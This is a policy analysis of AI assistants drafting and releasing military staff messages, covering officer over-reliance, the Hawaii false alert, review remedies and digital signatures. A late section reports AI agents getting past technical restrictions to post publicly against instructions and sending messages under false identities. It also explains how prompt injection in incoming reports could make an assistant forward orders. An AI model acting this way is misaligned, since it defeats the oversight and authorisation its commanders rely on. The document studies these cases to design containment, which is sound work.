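*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), a Military Strategy Magazine article about exercises at the US Army War College, describes the case most like staff work. In July 2025, a team on a course for theatre army staff asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built its thinking around it. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised the plan would not work. One of them still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The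 team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They watched one team and do not report how often officers accepted or corrected the system's output. But the episode shows that officers can build on a flawed text even when they have time to discuss it. The players needed half an hour of play to find a problem that a releaser would have to notice in 90 seconds.

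In another exercise that month, Army strategists wrote policy proposals in response to an imagined Chinese cyber attack. The students left out Taiwan, and the AI did not mention it either. The lead facilitator noticed and could supply what was missing because he remembered what earlier students had written when he ran the exercise with them.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, an officer of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The officer did not use AI, but the case shows how little a confirmation button can do. James Wiley, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), presented the official inquiry's early findings in *Remarks of James Wiley* (2018).

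The night supervisor decided to run an unannounced missile drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing shift and was not in position to supervise it. At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor called the day shift, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also included a sentence from the script for a real alert, "this is not a drill".

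Three warning officers heard the recording over a speaker. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". The officer chose a live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The software displayed the question "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and the alert went out at 8:07.

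The question had the same wording for tests and live alerts, and the screen did not show the text of the message again. An officer who had picked the wrong item by accident would have had little chance to notice. But an officer who believed a missile was coming would have wanted to send the alert, and would probably have given the same answer to a clearer question about their intention. The FCC could not interview the officer, and Wiley said the agency could not fully judge the officer's account. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (April 2018) accepted that the officer thought the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

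The agency discovered the mistake almost at once but took much longer to correct it:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert was live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert was false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops further transmission, which neither recalls the alert nor sends an all-clear |
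| 8:20 | The agency announces on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:30 | The agency calls federal emergency officials and gets through on the second attempt |
| 8:31 | An official logs in and writes a correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction over the systems that carried the alert |

The full correction took 38 minutes because the agency had never planned for a false alert. It had no prepared text and had to decide which type of message to use. When it reached the federal officials, they agreed on the type within 45 seconds.

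A "Release" button has the same weakness as the Hawaiian prompt. The releaser confirms that he wants to send the message, though it may be more useful to have him check whether the convoy leaves at 0530. The comparison is limited because the Hawaiian alert went to the public rather than to another headquarters, and the officer was sending a prepared text under a false belief, not reviewing someone else's draft.

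### What defenders of one-click release can answer

In 1990 the U.S. Army told releasers to keep messages moving and did not ask them to establish the facts. Defenders of one-click release can fairly reply that critics idealise the old check if they think releasers used to investigate every message. A releaser who looks over the markings and addressees and presses the button may be doing most of what the Army wanted. But this leaves the facts to the drafter and the staff sections, and one-click release does not ensure that any of them has read a machine's draft. The Army also expected the releaser to confirm the precedence, classification and staffing, which requires looking at the message.

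Defenders also say that the time saved on drafting can go to reading. Medical studies give this limited support:

- Clinicians saved about 20 seconds, or 7 percent, when they used an AI draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The New York University researchers behind the figure warned that reviewing and editing drafts might cancel the gain.
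- *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In pilots with real patients, the drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies, nearly all needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent.
- Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with a set of real responses and analysed 146,000 conversations involving 10,105 patients. They concluded that doctors might spend more time editing a draft than writing a reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

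Saving 20 seconds on each of 120 messages frees 40 minutes, while reading them at 90 seconds each takes three hours. The saving may be far larger for military reports in a fixed form, such as the World Cup task force's spot reports. But the drafter saves that time and the releaser needs it to read the messages, so a commander has to reassign it deliberately, for instance by having the logistics officer check each draft against the movement table before it reaches the releaser.

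Army doctrine writers offer a third answer, which is that people can read everything. Richard Creed, who directs the office at Fort Leavenworth that writes Army doctrine, said in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* that humans would review every line a language model produced. He added that this works only if they know their jobs. His writers seem to take the instruction seriously. In one case they kept only one sentence from three generated paragraphs. In another, an assistant based a test question on an outdated manual, and the person making the test caught the error only because they were an expert.

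Creed was stating a policy, and nobody has measured how many errors his writers miss. They also have advantages that a releaser lacks, because a manual has traditionally taken years to write and its author knows what it should say. A headquarters could adopt the same rule for messages, but it would have to keep the number of drafts low enough for people to follow the rule.

The critics are probably right about long queues of similar messages. In the coding experiment, participants paid less attention as they approved more requests. The critics' case is weaker for an occasional order that the releaser expects and understands.

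### Remedies for careless approval

No source tested the five most obvious remedies against one another or tried any of them on military messages. The remedies differ in their indirect support and their drawbacks.

| Remedy | Best support | Cost in a watch with 600 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on volume | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on | Some messages wait, or nobody writes them |
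| A second reader | The inquiry into the Hawaii alert | Up to 15 more hours of reading |
| Planted test errors | Researchers have used them to measure catch rates, but not to raise them | 18 minutes to read 12 test drafts |
| Marked changes | Research in favour of independent verification, at second hand | Little extra time |
| A delay before sending | The sequence of events in Hawaii | Slower delivery of every message held |

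Limiting the number of drafts addresses the cause of the problem most directly. A releaser who can spend four hours of his watch reading has time for 160 drafts at 90 seconds each, and a command could set that as its limit. The command could also stop its assistant from writing drafts that nobody requested. The New York health system generated a draft for every patient message, including the 80 percent that received no reply, so staff had more to review for no benefit.

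Changing releasers during a busy watch might also help, though the fifty requests in the coding experiment are not a suitable threshold because messages take longer to read than commands. Changing releasers would not be enough by itself, since the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The FCC told the Senate Commerce Committee that a second officer's approval would have prevented Hawaii's false missile alert, because the sender was the only person who believed the threat was real. Hawaii's emergency management agency now requires two officers to validate every alert and every test. The FCC's conclusion depends on the other officers having heard the word "exercise", but two people who read the same smooth draft, with no other source of information, may both miss the same mistake.

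In the illustrative watch, two readers who each catch 40 percent of errors would let about 11 of the 30 errors through if their mistakes were independent. If they always missed the same ones, 18 would go out. A command can make the second reading more independent by giving the second reader the movement table and asking them what the message should say.

The second reader could also be a program. In the coding experiment, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and the testers stopped only six that it allowed. The check did less well on real incidents, where Anthropic had earlier found that it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which the assistant went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic said that the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

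The check in this design receives the user's instructions and the proposed command but not the assistant's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. The same separation would suit messaging. A headquarters could have a program compare each time and place in a draft with the database, without using the assistant's summary. The program would catch 0350 in a draft if the database listed 0530, but it could not judge whether the commander wanted the division to hear about the delay yet.

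A command could measure how well its own releasers read by planting test errors. The software would insert a false draft into the queue and block it from leaving even if the releaser approved it, much as the coding experiment did. A releaser who catches eight of twenty planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about a fifth to about three-fifths, so one watch is too little to judge him on. Regular test errors might also keep releasers alert. Lyell and Coiera's finding about highly accurate machines gives that idea some support, but it comes from unplanned mistakes. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend letting planners see models fail in training, where a missed error harms nobody.

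Marking changes would show the releaser what differs from the last report or the order in force. This suits fragmentary orders, which consist mostly of changes. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs make people verify a machine's output for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A highlighted departure time might prompt the releaser to check it, or reassure him that the software already has. He may skip the text that isn't highlighted, and if the draft omits a condition, there is no text to highlight.

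A more demanding version would have him enter the departure time from the movement table before the draft appears. Much like the cadets, he would then have his own answer to compare with the machine's. This step might take ten seconds, and a command could require it only for messages that order troop movements.

A delay before transmission helps only if someone checks the message during it. The other officers in Hawaii learned that the alert was live when a phone sounded, a minute after it had gone out. If the software had held the alert for two minutes and displayed it to the whole room, they could have stopped it. A releaser working alone will seldom recheck a message he has approved, so a held message should also appear on the drafter's screen. Holding a Flash message for two minutes would use a fifth of its ten-minute objective, and a real missile warning could not wait that long. A Routine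 message has at least three hours, so the drafter could take ten minutes to read it before it goes out.

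## Whether anyone can prove and enforce who released a message

Second readers, delays and limits on message volume help only if a message cannot leave the headquarters without an officer's approval. Suppose a brigade's chief of staff logs in to the message system and lets an AI assistant sort incoming messages and prepare replies from his account. Later, a message goes to division, and the log shows his account, his role and the time. The entry would look the same whether he had read the message and pressed "Release" or the assistant had pressed it while he was away.

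A rule that only an officer may release messages means little in a headquarters where nobody can tell whether an officer or the assistant released them. Under a standing release rule, the logistics officer who reviews the assistant's reports each morning will miss anything it sent in the chief of staff's name. In chat, readers cannot tell whether a person or the assistant posted under a shared role name. A commander cannot measure whether one-click release is a real check if a program made some of the clicks.

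A command has to be able to stop a message that no authorised person has approved, and to establish afterwards who approved a message that was sent. It can have either ability without the other. If the assistant has no access to the send button, it can't release a message itself, but without a log an investigator may not learn which of four officers on shift approved a bad order. If access to the send button is unrestricted, even a perfect log won't stop a battalion from moving on an unauthorised order.

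### What proof of release requires

| What the command needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Separate identities for the drafter and the releaser | The assistant approves its own draft, and the log shows the chief of staff's name |
| A send function that the drafter cannot use | The assistant treats a reply as urgent and sends it without waiting |
| Approval tied to the exact text and addressees | The officer approves a departure at 0530, and the battalion receives 0350 |
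| A log of drafting and release that neither party can edit | The officer says he never saw the message, and nobody can show otherwise |
| A mark that the recipient can check | Someone types an officer's name under a false order, and the battalion obeys it |

Giving the assistant its own account is easy, and in Isode's software an administrator could put it in a role that only allows drafting. Keeping the assistant out of the officer's account is harder. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8520.03* (2023) makes a certificate on an identity card the preferred way for people to log in to unclassified systems. An assistant cannot carry a card, but an officer might insert his card just once, at the start of a session, and a program running in that session may then be able to act as him.

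It would be safer to require the releaser to enter the card's PIN again for each message. Software in the session could not easily do this for him, whereas it could easily make the single click that releases a message now. At five seconds each, entering the PIN for 120 messages would take ten minutes.

The command also has to control other ways the assistant could send messages. An assistant without send rights in the message system may still have an email account, so the command has to check for approval at a point that all outgoing mail must pass through.

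### How a mail system can check for approval

Melnikov (2016), in *Message Authorizing Email Header Field and Its Use*, describes such a check for military messages that travel as internet email. He wrote the document at Isode. It is informational and is not an internet standard, but its steps are exact enough to show where an assistant would meet an obstacle:

1. The drafter submits a message, signed or unsigned, with no approval attached.
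2. The mail server can divert it to a mailbox that releasers open.
3. The releaser's program verifies who sent the draft. It also looks for an approval that already bears the releaser's address, which could mean a fault or an attempt to get round him.
4. The releaser reviews the message. If he approves it, the program adds his address to an approval field and can add his digital signature.
5. Servers at the edge of the organisation's network verify the approval, and any signatures that go with it, before the message leaves.

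The last step does the most to contain an assistant because the servers check every outgoing message, regardless of which program wrote it or which ordinary account it came from.

Without a signature, the approval field is only a typed address. Melnikov warns that a malicious sender can add or change it, and he wants any software that relies on the field to verify a signature too. An assistant might enter a false approval without malice, because the chief of staff's address had appeared in that field on a hundred earlier messages.

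In 1990, U.S. Army communications centres did not validate releasers' signatures. Customers did have to complete a signature card before they could collect messages, so a centre could more easily check who had collected a message than who had approved it. Recipients could check even less, because the Army required the releasing official's signature only on copies sent by mail or courier. An old U.S. Air Force instruction for intelligence units was stricter. It required each unit to keep a current list of people who could release messages, so someone could at least check a signature against it.

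The Army also relied on a prohibition in AR 25-11, which forbade soldiers and Army employees to knowingly send a forged message or cause anyone to send one. The threat of punishment can deter a person. But if an assistant sent a message in the chief of staff's name while he was at breakfast, division would have a message that nobody in the brigade had approved. It is doubtful that anyone would have broken the rule, because the assistant is neither a soldier nor an employee and the chief of staff did not know about the message.

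### A draft that changes after approval

At 0208 a brigade operations officer approves a message that delays a battalion's departure until 0530 because a bridge on its route is closed. While the message waits two minutes in a queue, the assistant still has access to the draft and reformats it to match a template. In doing so, it changes 0530 to 0350 and adds a neighbouring battalion because the template lists one.

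If the system stores approval as a tick beside the draft, the tick remains after the time in the draft is changed. The message goes out with the wrong time, and the log records that the officer approved that draft. He approved an earlier version with 0530 in it, but he cannot prove this unless the log kept that text.

A digital signature prevents this. When the officer approves the message, his program calculates a short code from the text and signs the code with a private key that only he controls. Anyone with the matching public key can check that code against the text they received, and the check fails if even one digit has changed. The server can reject the message and return it to the officer, who may notice 0350.

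Melnikov holds releasers to the same standard. A releaser who alters a draft in a way that breaks its signatures becomes the drafter and has to apply the protections again. The releaser's program also removes the addresses of everyone who approved the earlier version. One late correction can therefore make three people read the message again. The Army's advice not to hold a message for punctuation makes sense here too, because leaving a misplaced comma alone keeps the approvals intact.

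The extra battalion on the address list is harder to detect. Isode notes that a signature may cover the body of a message but not its headers, where the addresses are. An approved text could then go out with a valid signature to people the officer never considered. To prevent that, the signature has to cover the headers too. Melnikov says a program can do this by wrapping the whole message before signing it.

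Isode forwards the draft to the releaser inside an outer message. When the releaser approves the draft, the software takes the addressees and precedence from the draft itself, so instructions in the outer message cannot redirect it. The releaser can therefore be confident that he is looking at the right message when he approves it. The format does not lock the draft after approval, so a command would still want a signature.

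A text can also become wrong without changing. If the engineers open the bridge at 0240, a message that was right at 0208 will hold the battalion back for no reason. Isode lets the drafter set an expiry time for a draft, which is a useful limit when an assistant writes drafts faster than officers can read them.

### Whose signature it is

Formal messaging has had digital signatures for about two decades. NATO's current standard is STANAG 4406, *Military Message Handling System (MMHS)* (2006). Isode lists signatures and security labels among the standard's main advantages over the older family of standards, and describes the equivalent for the five nations behind ACP 121 as broadly similar.

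American rules have changed in a way that matters for AI assistants. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The Defense Message System and Associated Legacy Message Processing Systems* (2010) required a designated official to approve each organisational message. The message had to carry a signature from the time of release and leave an audit trail. It also had to provide for non-repudiation, meaning that the sender could not credibly deny having sent it.

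*Organizational Messaging Service* (2025), the current Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, still requires approval before release, but the non-repudiation it promises is "of the sending organization". The central service traces messages between organisations and leaves each organisation to handle its own messages before they enter the service. Division can therefore prove that a message came from the brigade, which fits the old principle that the sender is a command. Only the brigade's own system, where the assistant works, can show whether an officer approved the message and which one.

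The 2025 wording, which calls for "prior approval for release by an originating organization", may also matter to supporters of standing release rules. A commander who approves a class of messages in advance could claim to have given that approval. A stricter reader would say that nobody can approve a message before it is written, and the instruction does not settle the point.

Sometimes a server signs a message on the user's behalf. The Defense Message System first gave every user a security card, an arrangement that the Joint Chiefs of Staff called cumbersome. In a later design, the user logs in, and a server looks up what that user may send and does the security processing. Isode sells a mail server that can sign messages, verify signatures and remove them. A server's signature shows that the instruction to send the message came from a session logged in as an authorised releaser. If the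 assistant is working in the chief of staff's session, the server will also sign messages the assistant sends.

Ordinary military email has moved in the same direction. The Department of the Navy's *DON Digital Signature and Encryption Policy for Emails Containing PII* cites guidance from 2004, repeated in 2008, that told users to sign emails that needed integrity or non-repudiation. A signature then meant that the sender had at least thought about whether to sign. By 2023, the US Coast Guard was adding a signature to all outgoing desktop email, and users could no longer remove it (Duda, 2023, *Coming soon*).

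The U.S. Air Force's *Secure Email Using Outlook 2016* tells card users that a signature guarantees a message came from the person who claims to have sent it. This is reasonable advice for a user who types her own email, but it is less reliable if her AI assistant can open a new message and send it while her card is still in the reader.

Proof of who released a message can also be lost at a gateway. According to Isode, a gateway that changes a signed header has to strip the signature and apply a new one. An allied headquarters on the far side would then have only the gateway's signature as assurance that the message was in order, and would have to ask the sending nation for any further proof.

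Server signatures still protect a message in transit and stop outsiders from forging one. But a command that wants proof of an officer's approval needs him to sign the message with his own key when he releases it. Telos' *Organizational Messaging* advertises a message-handling system that works with public-key certificates and that the Defense Department's network agency has adopted. A command setting up such a system should find out whether each release uses the officer's own key or the server's.

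### AI agents that sent messages without permission

Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 are reasons to keep these controls even if a commander tells the assistant never to send anything. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a long-running model whose users had told it to post its results only internally. The model got past technical restrictions and posted them publicly, following instructions in a document it had read. In August, the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute described agents that took unauthorized actions, including sending messages to real people under false identities.

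OpenAI's case is better evidence about whether a model will follow instructions, because the model acted against a clear one. The British institute had not told its agents to avoid such behaviour, so its case shows why a commander should not assume that an assistant will know what is off limits. Both cases came from research settings, and neither shows how often a drafting assistant in a headquarters would do the same. The institute cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions. But a brigade sends messages every day for years, and one false order could move troops.

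AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". In messaging, that means removing the assistant's ability to send messages instead of telling it not to send them. Technical limits can also fail, as they did at OpenAI, so the log and the outgoing check should run on machines the assistant cannot reach.

The assistant may also act on instructions from outside the headquarters. Language models receive both their instructions and their source material as text and do not always keep the two apart, so an assistant can treat a sentence in an incoming message as a command. Planting such a sentence deliberately is called prompt injection, but the same mistake can happen without anyone intending it. If a neighbouring brigade's report ends with "pass to all units", an assistant might simply forward it, whereas a staff officer would recognise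 the line as a request to consider.

Checking the signature on the incoming message does not help, because the neighbouring brigade really did send it. The assistant's permissions matter more. If it can only draft messages, the planted sentence produces a strange draft, which an officer may stop. But if it can also send them, the result goes out as the receiving brigade's own message, with a valid signature from that brigade's server.

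### What a signature cannot show

Even the officer's own signature shows only that he approved a message, not that he read it, and the experiments on doctors and programmers give reason to doubt that people always read what they approve. A log could record how long the draft was open on his screen. Three seconds on a two-page order would be fairly good evidence that he did not read it. Ten minutes would prove little, since he might have been on the telephone, and officers who knew about the timer would soon learn to leave drafts open.

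Software also cannot verify who or what is using a key. Melnikov defines the releaser as the mailbox of a user or a group of users, and he allows a program to do part of the review, such as a search for keywords. If a military command connected an assistant to the releasing mailbox and gave it the key, the assistant's messages would pass all the servers' checks. The software can enforce a rule that nothing leaves without the releaser's key, but only the command can make sure that a person holds the key.

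Non-repudiation is meant to stop people from denying what they did, but it also makes false accusations equally hard to deny. If the assistant can use the chief of staff's key, the chief of staff will find it very hard to convince an inquiry that he did not approve the 8:40 message. Officers therefore have a personal interest in having the system require a PIN for each release, even if it slows them down.

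For commands that do not want recipients to know the releaser's name, Melnikov suggests a group address. The division can then verify that someone in the brigade's releasing group approved the message, but not who, and that is enough for the division to act on it. Anyone who needs the name has to get it from the brigade's log, so a reliable log matters more in a command that hides names than in one that prints them.

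Signed receipts have a similar weakness. *Enhanced Security Services for S/MIME* (Hoffman, 1999) describes how a sender can request one inside the signature on a message. Such a receipt can show that the message reached the battalion's system, but if an assistant handles the battalion's mail, the receipt does not show that any person there knows about the new departure time.

### Whether to tell recipients that a machine wrote the message

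Even if the brigade gives the assistant its own identity, has an officer sign each message with his own key, and records both in the log, the division could still ask which messages a machine wrote.

Machine drafts lack the hesitant phrasing that can prompt a reader to telephone, but with a label he would know to check the facts another way. If the brigade discovered that its assistant had been confusing departure and arrival times since Tuesday, the labels would also let the division pull out every affected message instead of doubting everything the brigade had sent.

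However, the brigade is responsible for its messages no matter who drafted them. No division asks whether a lieutenant or a major wrote the convoy message, and labeling the messages an assistant drafted might suggest that the brigade stands behind them less. A battalion commander who sees the label on an urgent order might lose minutes confirming it. An enemy who obtained the labeled messages would learn which headquarters used assistants, and therefore where an instruction planted for an assistant might work.

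Authorship is also hard to define. The plans officer in Louisiana dictated an order that software put into paragraphs, and it is unclear whether that order should carry the label. If the brigade labels everything an assistant has touched, nearly every message may carry the label within a year, and readers will stop noticing it. The label's wording could even raise trust when it should lower it. Assurances about testing made the West Point cadets more willing to follow advice, so a phrase such as "AI-checked" might discourage the recipient from checking the message.

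The arguments against a label are stronger when an officer has approved the message. The brigade should record in its own log which version of the assistant wrote the text, so it can trace a fault and warn the recipients. The division does not need that information to act on the message.

No officer approves each message that goes out under a standing release rule, but the division will assume one did, because that has always been the convention. Such a message should say that it went out under a standing rule and name the officer who signed the rule and can answer questions about it. A clerk who receives a strange fuel report at midnight would then know that nobody in the brigade had looked at it, and which officer to contact.
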